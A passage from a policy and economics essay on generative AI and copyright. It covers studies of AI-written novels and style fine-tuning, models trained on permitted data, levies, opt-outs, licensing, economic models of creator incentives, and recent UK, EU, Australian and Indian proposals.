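Chakrabarty and colleagues ran a similar text search in their 2026 study of self-published novels on Amazon. They looked for expressions of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water".

Among the 50 highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, these expressions covered 45.0% of the text, compared with 37.7% in the 50 highest-earning novels with no AI text. Among the top 200 AI-heavy novels, a tenfold increase in revenue went with 7.6 percentage points more coverage. Novels without AI text showed no clear link between coverage and revenue.

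The human-written bestsellers also had a high overlap figure, about twice the 19.1% average for books that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The shared habits of genre fiction probably explain much of the overlap, so it does not establish that successful AI novels make money by reusing other authors' expression. The difference between the two revenue trends is also uncertain, since a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in sixteen.

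Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot show copying from any particular book. It also cannot show that a model learned a phrase from the books that contain it, or that readers bought a novel because of such phrases. To use this result to estimate the effect of training, researchers would have to generate novels with a model that had never seen those books, then check whether both the overlap and the sales fell.

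### Training on one author's books

The clearest evidence that training on particular works matters comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning helps a model imitate famous authors. First, 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages by the author being imitated.

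The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passages that the writers and models were imitating. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

The study reports odds ratios, which can make effects seem larger than they are. For example, an odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI passage about 74% of the time. The table converts all the results to percentages like this one.

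| Readers and question | Chose AI, prompted models | Chose AI, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert readers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author. The human writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the $81 does not include the work of turning raw passages into a novel.

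*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a related study with similar results, describes fine-tuning on copyrighted books as "a form of style extraction". A developer who fine-tunes a model on one novelist's books to produce imitations will find it hard to argue that those books made no difference, because the disputed works are few and the experiment compares models with and without the extra training.

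The experiment is much weaker evidence about general training. GPT-4o had probably learned from many copyrighted books before the experiment, perhaps including the ones used in it. The experiment measures what a second, targeted round of copying added, so it cannot show how well a model would write if it had never seen any protected books.

The experiment also did not include a model fine-tuned on different authors. The chosen author's books must account for much of the improvement in style, but they might not account for the improvement in quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that fine-tuning helped partly by removing clichés, and fine-tuning on good public-domain novels might do that too.

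Readers compared the quality of the AI passages with that of imitations by other people, not with the famous authors' own writing. A reader who prefers a machine's imitation of Rushdie to a student's may still buy Rushdie's next novel. The people who wrote the imitations have more reason to worry, because they might hope to be paid for such work. Current models are also much stronger than those in the experiment, so fine-tuning may now improve less on a good prompt.

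### Models trained on permitted material

Clean models come closest to the comparison in the formula. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes CommonCanvas, a family of image generators trained on Creative Commons pictures, whose owners allow reuse on certain conditions. Human evaluators rated the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, though it was trained on less than 3% as many pictures as the LAION collection contains. That suggests a developer could have built a comparable generator without most of the disputed pictures, although CommonCanvas came out roughly a year after Stable Diffusion 2.

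Clean models can still contain protected expression. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader generated by a CommonCanvas model trained only on Creative Commons photographs, presumably because people had shared photographs of costumes and toys. An analyst who treats such a model as completely clean may underestimate the effect of training on protected work.

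In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about 9 million photographs, after filtering out nearly all paintings, drawings and other art. They then gave it 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. When they asked people which picture better matched an artist's style, 76.2% chose this model's output over that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on vast amounts of art but was given only the artist's name.

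That comparison favours the photograph model, because only that model had just been trained on sample paintings. When both models received the samples, they did about equally well at restyling existing pictures. But when Stable Diffusion used another imitation technique, people chose the photograph model only 31.5% of the time, so large-scale training on art still gave some advantage.

Attribution tools can also miss the works from which a model learned a style. In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the tool ranked ordinary photographs as the five most important training pictures for an image in the style of Matisse. The model had been trained on almost no art before the researchers gave it the sample paintings, so it must have learned the style from those paintings.

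If these results hold for current generators, a few of an illustrator's pictures may matter more to imitations of her style than millions of pictures by other artists. That helps her case against a company that collects those pictures to imitate her, but not much against the developer of the underlying model, who may never have copied them, since a customer can supply them later. If a model learns most of what it needs to draw a convincing fox from the photographs, illustrators should not claim the part of the loss that comes from copying photographers' work.

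Several companies now sell generators that they say were trained on licensed or otherwise permitted material. *Dream machine* (2026), a draft about the creative economy, lists products from Adobe, Getty Images and Bria, among others. PetaPixel's *Ethical AI Image Generator Bria Releases Next-Gen Model* (2025) reports Bria's claim that its model performs comparably to leading rivals such as Flux. Even if the model is as good as Bria says, that does not show how many commissions illustrators lose to it. A generator trained on permitted material may also sell badly because its developer has less money for computing or marketing, rather than because its training data left out unlicensed pictures.

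An economist could test the market effect more directly. Publishers with real commissions to place would see an illustrator's offer at her usual price beside a picture from either the actual generator or a clean one, chosen at random. The two generators should be similar in size and age and cost the same to use. If the actual generator won 230 of every 1,000 commissions and the clean one won 184, then 80% of the loss would have occurred even with the clean generator. That result would be the first evidence for the $46,000 figure.

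## Choosing whether to limit training, deployment or neither

In the invented illustration market, AI costs illustrators $230,000 a month. They would have kept $46,000 of that if developers had built their generators without the disputed pictures. A judge could count the whole loss, only the $46,000, or only the sales lost to outputs that copy protected expression. The last amount is close to zero if hardly any of the generated pictures copy an illustrator's work.

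| What counts | Monthly loss | Normal exploitation | Unreasonable prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All displacement | $230,000 | Conflict | Unreasonable unless developers pay a large sum |
| Training contribution | $46,000 | Arguable conflict | Probably unreasonable unless developers pay a moderate sum |
| Copying outputs only | Close to $0 | No conflict | Reasonable without payment |

Without AI, the illustrators would have earned $950,000 a month, so their total loss is 24% of that income. The WTO panel would surely have called that significant. But a clean generator would still cost them $184,000 a month even if the law abolished the training exception, so it is hard to blame the exception for that part of the loss.

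The training contribution avoids that problem. It is about 5% of the illustrators' income, and since the panel set no minimum percentage, a judge could decide either way on normal exploitation. The lost income would have come from commissions for new pictures, so it is weak evidence that the copied pictures lost their normal market. Unreasonable prejudice is easier to establish because it covers legitimate interests as well as exclusive rights, and a payment of about $46,000 a month might cure it.

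If only outputs that copy a work count, lost sales are no reason to limit training. An illustrator can still sue over a near copy of her drawing of a fox.

The choice of condition also limits the remedies. On the usual reading, an exception that conflicts with normal exploitation is not permitted even if it provides for payment. In his Wolters Kluwer post, Senftleben warns that finding such a conflict would leave legislators only the option of enforcing copyright in full and hoping that developers buy licences and publishers share the money with authors.

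| Remedy | What it stops | Who gets paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required licences | Unlicensed training | Mostly owners of large collections | Licensed models still displace people |
| Opt-out | Training on reserved works | Owners who opt out and then sell licences | Individuals struggle to use it |
| Training levy | Very little | Creators, through collecting societies | Developers can train abroad |
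| Output filter | Near copies and some imitations | Nobody | Most competing pictures pass through |
| Limit on competing uses | AI pictures in chosen markets | Nobody directly | Providers rarely know what a picture is for |
| Levy on AI revenue | Very little | Creators, through collecting societies | The right rate is uncertain |
| Platform rules | Floods of uploads, or their promotion | Nobody directly | The platform can drop them at any time |
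| Public support | Nothing | People who have lost work | It depends on public budgets |

### Licences, opt-outs and levies on training

A law that requires a licence for all training gives illustrators the right to refuse, but it may not bring back their commissions. If developers switched to open or licensed material, as Senftleben warns they could, illustrators in the invented market would still lose $184,000 a month to generators trained on that material. Most of them would receive nothing, because the licence fees would go to stock agencies and other large copyright owners.

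The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some evidence on who gets licensing deals. The Independent Publishers' Guild said 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were actively discussing it. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents individual creators, said few deals had benefited them and any payments would be very small. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that negotiated deals can leave out many independent creators.

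The Council of Europe draft resolution in Jensen's report would strengthen the weaker side in negotiations. If talks failed, either side could ask for binding arbitration. Each would make a final offer and the arbitrator would pick one, which discourages extreme demands. Courts would also presume that a commercial model had used protected works if its developer broke the transparency rules. This presumption would help an illustrator prove that her work was copied, but not how much income she lost as a result.

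National training rules also have limited reach, because copyright law applies where the copying happens. Large developers told the UK government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English court held that a model trained abroad was not an infringing copy, since there was no evidence that it contained any of the relevant works. That ruling was under appeal in March 2026. If it stands, British illustrators could lose commissions to imported models even if Britain required licences for all training on its territory.

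#### Opt-outs and the ban on formalities

According to the UK government's report, an exception with an opt-out would change little if most owners opted out, because developers would still need licences. If opting out were too difficult for most people, the result would be much like an exception with no opt-out.

Opt-outs also have practical problems. Wolters Kluwer's post on market dilution points out that an opt-out cannot protect works already in a training set. It also cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared crawlers to get round websites' instructions.

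Courts disagree about what makes an opt-out valid. IFRRO's *AI Governance Guide*, published by the international federation of collecting societies for text and images, reports that a Danish court accepted a plain-language prohibition, while Dutch and Hungarian courts wanted one in a technical format. Cullen International's *Global trends in copyright and AI* (2026) compared 14 jurisdictions and found none with a fully operational, mandatory opt-out.

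The article on functional substitution objects that a machine-readable reservation is a formality that Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention prohibits, because an author who does nothing loses her right to forbid the copying.

A defender of opt-outs can reply that the Berne Convention lets countries permit some copying outright, so an exception with an opt-out gives the author more control than the same exception without one. This reply works only if the exception would pass the three-step test without the opt-out. If it passes only because owners can opt out, an author's protection depends on her taking a formal step.

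Berne also contains an opt-out. Article 10*bis* lets countries allow the press to reprint articles on current economic, political or religious topics unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. So the treaty's drafters did not object to every reservation, though one could answer that they had to write this one into the text. I think the formality objection is respectable but not decisive.

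#### A charge for training

A training levy lets developers copy works without permission but charges them for it, for example based on the number of works or the amount of computing they use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests taxing activities that are easy to measure instead of tracing AI's effect on each creator, with credits or exemptions for firms that pay creators or disclose their training data.

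A charge on training is easy to calculate but only loosely related to harm. A developer that copies a billion pictures for a model nobody uses would pay more than one that copies a million for a model that takes over picture-book illustration. Developers could also avoid the charge by training in another country.

### Filters, limits on use and platform rules

Countries can regulate deployment even when the training happened abroad, because the provider is selling to local customers.

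An output filter blocks near copies or refuses requests that name a living artist. It prevents direct substitution and some imitations, but publishers can still describe an artist's style, such as "loose ink outlines with pale washes", without naming the artist. If the developer has released the model's weights, users can also run the model without the filter.

A stricter rule would ban certain competing uses, such as making picture-book illustrations for sale with a model trained on unlicensed pictures. The provider often can't tell whether a picture of a fox is for a published book or a birthday invitation, so the rule would have to be enforced mainly against publishers. They would have to find out how each generator was trained before using even a picture that doesn't itself infringe copyright. This would protect illustrators' commissions better than a filter, but it would come close to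 giving them a right to block competition in ideas and styles.

Refusing copyright to AI-generated pictures is simpler. A publisher that cannot stop rivals from reprinting its AI-generated pictures has a reason to hire an illustrator instead. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) cites a study that found prices for AI-generated art projects on major freelance platforms fell by about 32% after an American court held such art uncopyrightable. The UK has protected computer-generated works with no human author since 1988, but the government now proposes to end that protection. Publishers can get round such a rule by having a person rework the picture enough to earn copyright, but that still creates some paid work.

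Platforms can act without a change in the law. In 2023, Amazon limited each self-publishing account to three new titles a day. That stops the most extreme flooding but allows one account more than 1,000 books a year. The music streaming service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. This addresses human musicians' loss of attention more directly than a cap on uploads. Since streaming services divide royalties by plays, it should also protect some of those musicians' income. Both rules are voluntary, and a platform that sells its own AI tools may prefer not to have them.

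### Setting the rate of a levy

A levy on AI revenue reaches imported models and grows with their sales. To replace a given loss, the rate is

levy rate = loss to replace ÷ AI revenue

Suppose providers earn $400,000 a month from generated pictures in the illustration segment. An 11.5% levy would raise $46,000 a month, enough to cover the part of the loss attributed to training. Covering the whole loss of $230,000 a month would take a levy of 57.5%.

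These rates are only as precise as the estimates behind them. If the training contribution is between $11,500 and $115,000, the lower rate could be between about 3% and 29%. The revenue is also hard to define, because many customers pay a flat subscription for a chatbot that draws pictures, writes emails and fixes spreadsheets. Someone has to decide how much of that subscription to attribute to illustration.

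The two rates should also apply to different providers. The 11.5% compensates illustrators for the use of unlicensed pictures, so providers of clean generators should not owe it. If those providers earned $100,000 of the $400,000, the others would have to pay 15.3% to raise the same $46,000. But a 57.5% levy makes up for losses that clean generators also cause, so it would make sense to charge every provider. It would then be a tax on AI to support people it displaces, which copyright does little to justify.

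Senftleben hopes that a levy would also help people compete, because providers would pass on the cost. To earn the same amount per picture after the levy, a provider would have to raise its price by 13% at the lower rate and 135% at the higher one. If a generated picture costs $2, the higher rate would raise the price to about $4.70, while an illustrator in the example charges $90. Few publishers would switch back to illustrators because of that increase. Closing the gap would take a charge of $88 on a $2 picture, which would practically be a ban.

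The money then has to be divided among the illustrators. Dividing $46,000 in proportion to what they earned before AI gives each of them about 4.6 cents for every dollar of former income. Payments based on how much each artist's work influenced the model sound fairer, but the methods for measuring influence are unreliable. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), which models payments to musicians, finds that when measurements are noisy, the best contract relies more on fixed fees and both creators and platforms are worse off. A simple formula that everyone can check is probably better for now.

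### Free, paid and consent-only training

The authors of the functional substitution proposal would use different remedies for different kinds of training. Their summary on the Wolters Kluwer blog sorts training into three tiers:

1. Developers may train freely for genuinely non-commercial research, or if effective and verifiable safeguards stop the model's output from substituting for human works.
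2. They must pay a levy for commercial training that produces at least moderately transformative output. The levy should reflect verifiable market impact. The authors expect most training to fall here.
3. They need the author's consent to train on works made specifically for AI training, such as curated datasets, or to build models whose less transformative output competes with human works at scale.

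This approach matches the remedy to the harm. A university can study brushstrokes without paying, while a company that sells imitations of picture books needs permission first. It also gives developers a reason to build good safeguards, since these could move a commercial model into the free tier.

Developers need to know the rules before they start copying, but the tier depends partly on what happens after the model is on sale. The same model might draw an advertisement, replace a watercolour illustrator and help a researcher analyse old prints. If orders for picture-book art collapse two years after the model's release, the developer may learn that it needed consent for copies it has already made. Regulators could reduce this problem by assigning tiers based on the developer's planned products and safeguards, but then the levy could not depend on measured harm until data arrived.

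Most of the argument would also be about where the paid tier ends and the consent tier begins. The hypothetical generator makes new pictures, which suggests the paid tier, but it also competes with illustrators at scale, which suggests the consent tier. An illustrator and a developer could each cite the proposal in their own favor with some justification.

### Supporting creators without changing copyright

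A government could decide that competition without copying is lawful and still help the people who lose from it. It could pay for retraining, extend unemployment benefits to freelancers, or commission more human-made art for schools and libraries.

Public support can reach people who have no copyright claim. A recent art school graduate may lose her first commissions to AI without having published any pictures for a developer to copy, and a proofreader may lose work without owning any copyright. Public support also does not require an estimate of how much training contributed to their loss, because the reason a person lost work does not change how much help she needs.

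A levy can be the right size to compensate for copying and still do almost nothing for illustrators who have lost their jobs. In the invented market, the 300 illustrators who left had each earned about $533 a month, or $160,000 together. Replacing half of that income would cost $80,000 a month. A copyright levy of $46,000, split equally among all 1,000 illustrators, would give each of the 300 only $46.

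Public support makes taxpayers pay for losses from which AI companies profit, and it gives illustrators no say over the use of their work. If unpaid training does cause an illustrator unreasonable prejudice, a job-retraining grant to someone else is unlikely to remedy it.

### Economic models of creators' incentives and AI quality

Lost income matters to economists partly because it may stop people from making new work, which both audiences and AI developers want. Several theoretical models compare that risk with the downside of giving developers less to train on. None of the results below is based on measured market losses, so they mainly help show which facts matter.

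#### Free training, full copyright or payment after harm

In *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2024) considers one AI developer and a very large number of creators who cannot negotiate with it. The creators decide how much to invest in quality, and the developer decides how good a model to build. The model can leak, meaning its users sometimes get a creator's content without buying it.

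Full copyright gives creators the strongest incentive to invest, but the developer then trains on none of their work and builds a worse model. Free training does the opposite. With simple formulas for costs and demand, Gans finds that free training is better for society when

γ > h² ÷ 2(1 − h)

Here h is the average probability of a leak, and γ measures how strongly the creators' content reduces the cost of building a better model. To justify taking that content for free, γ has to exceed 0.025 if h is 20%, and ten times as much, 0.25, if h is 50%.

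Gans argues that a third system can work better than both. Developers may train on everything, but they must compensate creators for lost profits if the harm to them turns out to exceed a threshold. Creators then invest more than under free training, and developers still get all the data. The system requires developers to remain profitable after paying, and Gans accepts that calculating damages may be costly.

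That cost is the main difficulty for illustrators. Each would have to prove her own loss, and in the invented market any one illustrator's pictures contribute nothing when measured alone. Also, the harm in Gans's model comes from users getting the original content, so his result applies much more to direct substitution than to market dilution. In separate work, he found that copyright protection can be desirable where negotiation is possible.

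#### When developers need new work

Yang and Zhang also consider how the problem changes over time. In their model, people choose between making work themselves, making it with AI and making nothing. The AI company improves its system by training on human work, either from an existing stock or newly made.

When there is plenty of existing work to train on, letting AI companies use it for free is best for everyone, because it improves the model without reducing the supply of data. Yang and Zhang give video generators as an example. When the existing work is nearly used up, as they suggest it is for language models, free training can leave the company with too little new work to learn from. Requiring a moderate payment to creators then improves the model, but if the payment is very high, the model doesn't improve because the company stops buying data, and creators earn no more than if training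 were free.

So the case for payment may get stronger as AI matures. Artists can also withhold work long before developers run out of training data, as they did on DeviantArt. But Yang and Zhang treat AI output as typically transformative and assume that consumers don't use the AI directly. They leave out the publisher who generates a picture of a fox instead of hiring an illustrator, so their finding that free training can benefit everyone is weak evidence that it would benefit illustrators.

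#### Bargaining power

Strong copyright may not get creators paid enough either. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dominant AI company can underpay them even when negotiating costs nothing. The company prefers representative data, so the most original creators are underpaid the most. In the long run, creators rely more on AI, their work becomes more alike, and the model trained on it gets worse.

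Their remedy is an intermediary that negotiates for all creators together and pays each according to her contribution. This resembles a collecting society, but in the model the intermediary knows everyone's contributions exactly. A real intermediary would have to estimate them with rough formulas.

#### Payment that increases displacement

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) studies a marketplace that sells both pictures made by people and pictures from its own AI. The marketplace needs artists to stay because it loses their training data if they leave.

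If a marketplace pays artists nothing for their data, it has to keep human pictures cheap enough for the artists to make sales and stay. If it must share its AI revenue with them, they will stay even if they sell nothing. The marketplace can then raise the price of human pictures and steer customers to AI, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

For example, suppose two artists' pictures have quality scores of 0.6 and 0.8. The artists receive a third of revenue, staying on the site costs each artist 4% of her quality score, and the AI gets all its quality from their work. With these numbers, payment for data in the model reduces the weaker artist's share of customers from 17% to zero and raises the AI's share from 47% to 95%. Both artists still earn more, because their share of AI revenue exceeds what they lose in sales, but customers are worse off.

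This seriously qualifies Senftleben's hope that payment would help human work compete. It applies best to companies like Shutterstock that sell both products and need a continuing supply of pictures. A provider that sells only AI pictures cannot raise the price of human ones, and a provider that has already copied everything it wants has less reason to keep artists happy. In either case, a legislature has to decide whether it wants illustrators to have income or work, since a levy may provide one without the other.

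### Government proposals

When the UK government opened a consultation in December 2024, it preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out. Only 3% of respondents supported this option, but many replies followed templates circulated by campaigners, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer preferred this approach. It chose no replacement and decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now.

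Little had changed by the autumn. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* calls for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government replied on 27 August that it was still reviewing how creators can control their work. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of Parliament's culture committee, told a minister in the letter *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026) that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take. She also asked which minister was responsible for the subject.

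The European Parliament passed a resolution on generative AI in March 2026. According to Encompass' *Copyright Is becoming industrial policy*, Parliament called the present rules inadequate for the technology and asked for an additional licensing framework and stronger control for copyright owners. The resolution does not change the law, and only the European Commission can formally propose a new directive. Australia may be moving towards the option that Britain dropped. IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked opt-out plan in October.

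An Indian government committee proposed a mandatory licence in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect and distribute royalties. This would spare illustrators the work of opting out and give those without bargaining power a claim to payment. But on the usual reading of the three-step test, the licence would pass only if training does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the works.
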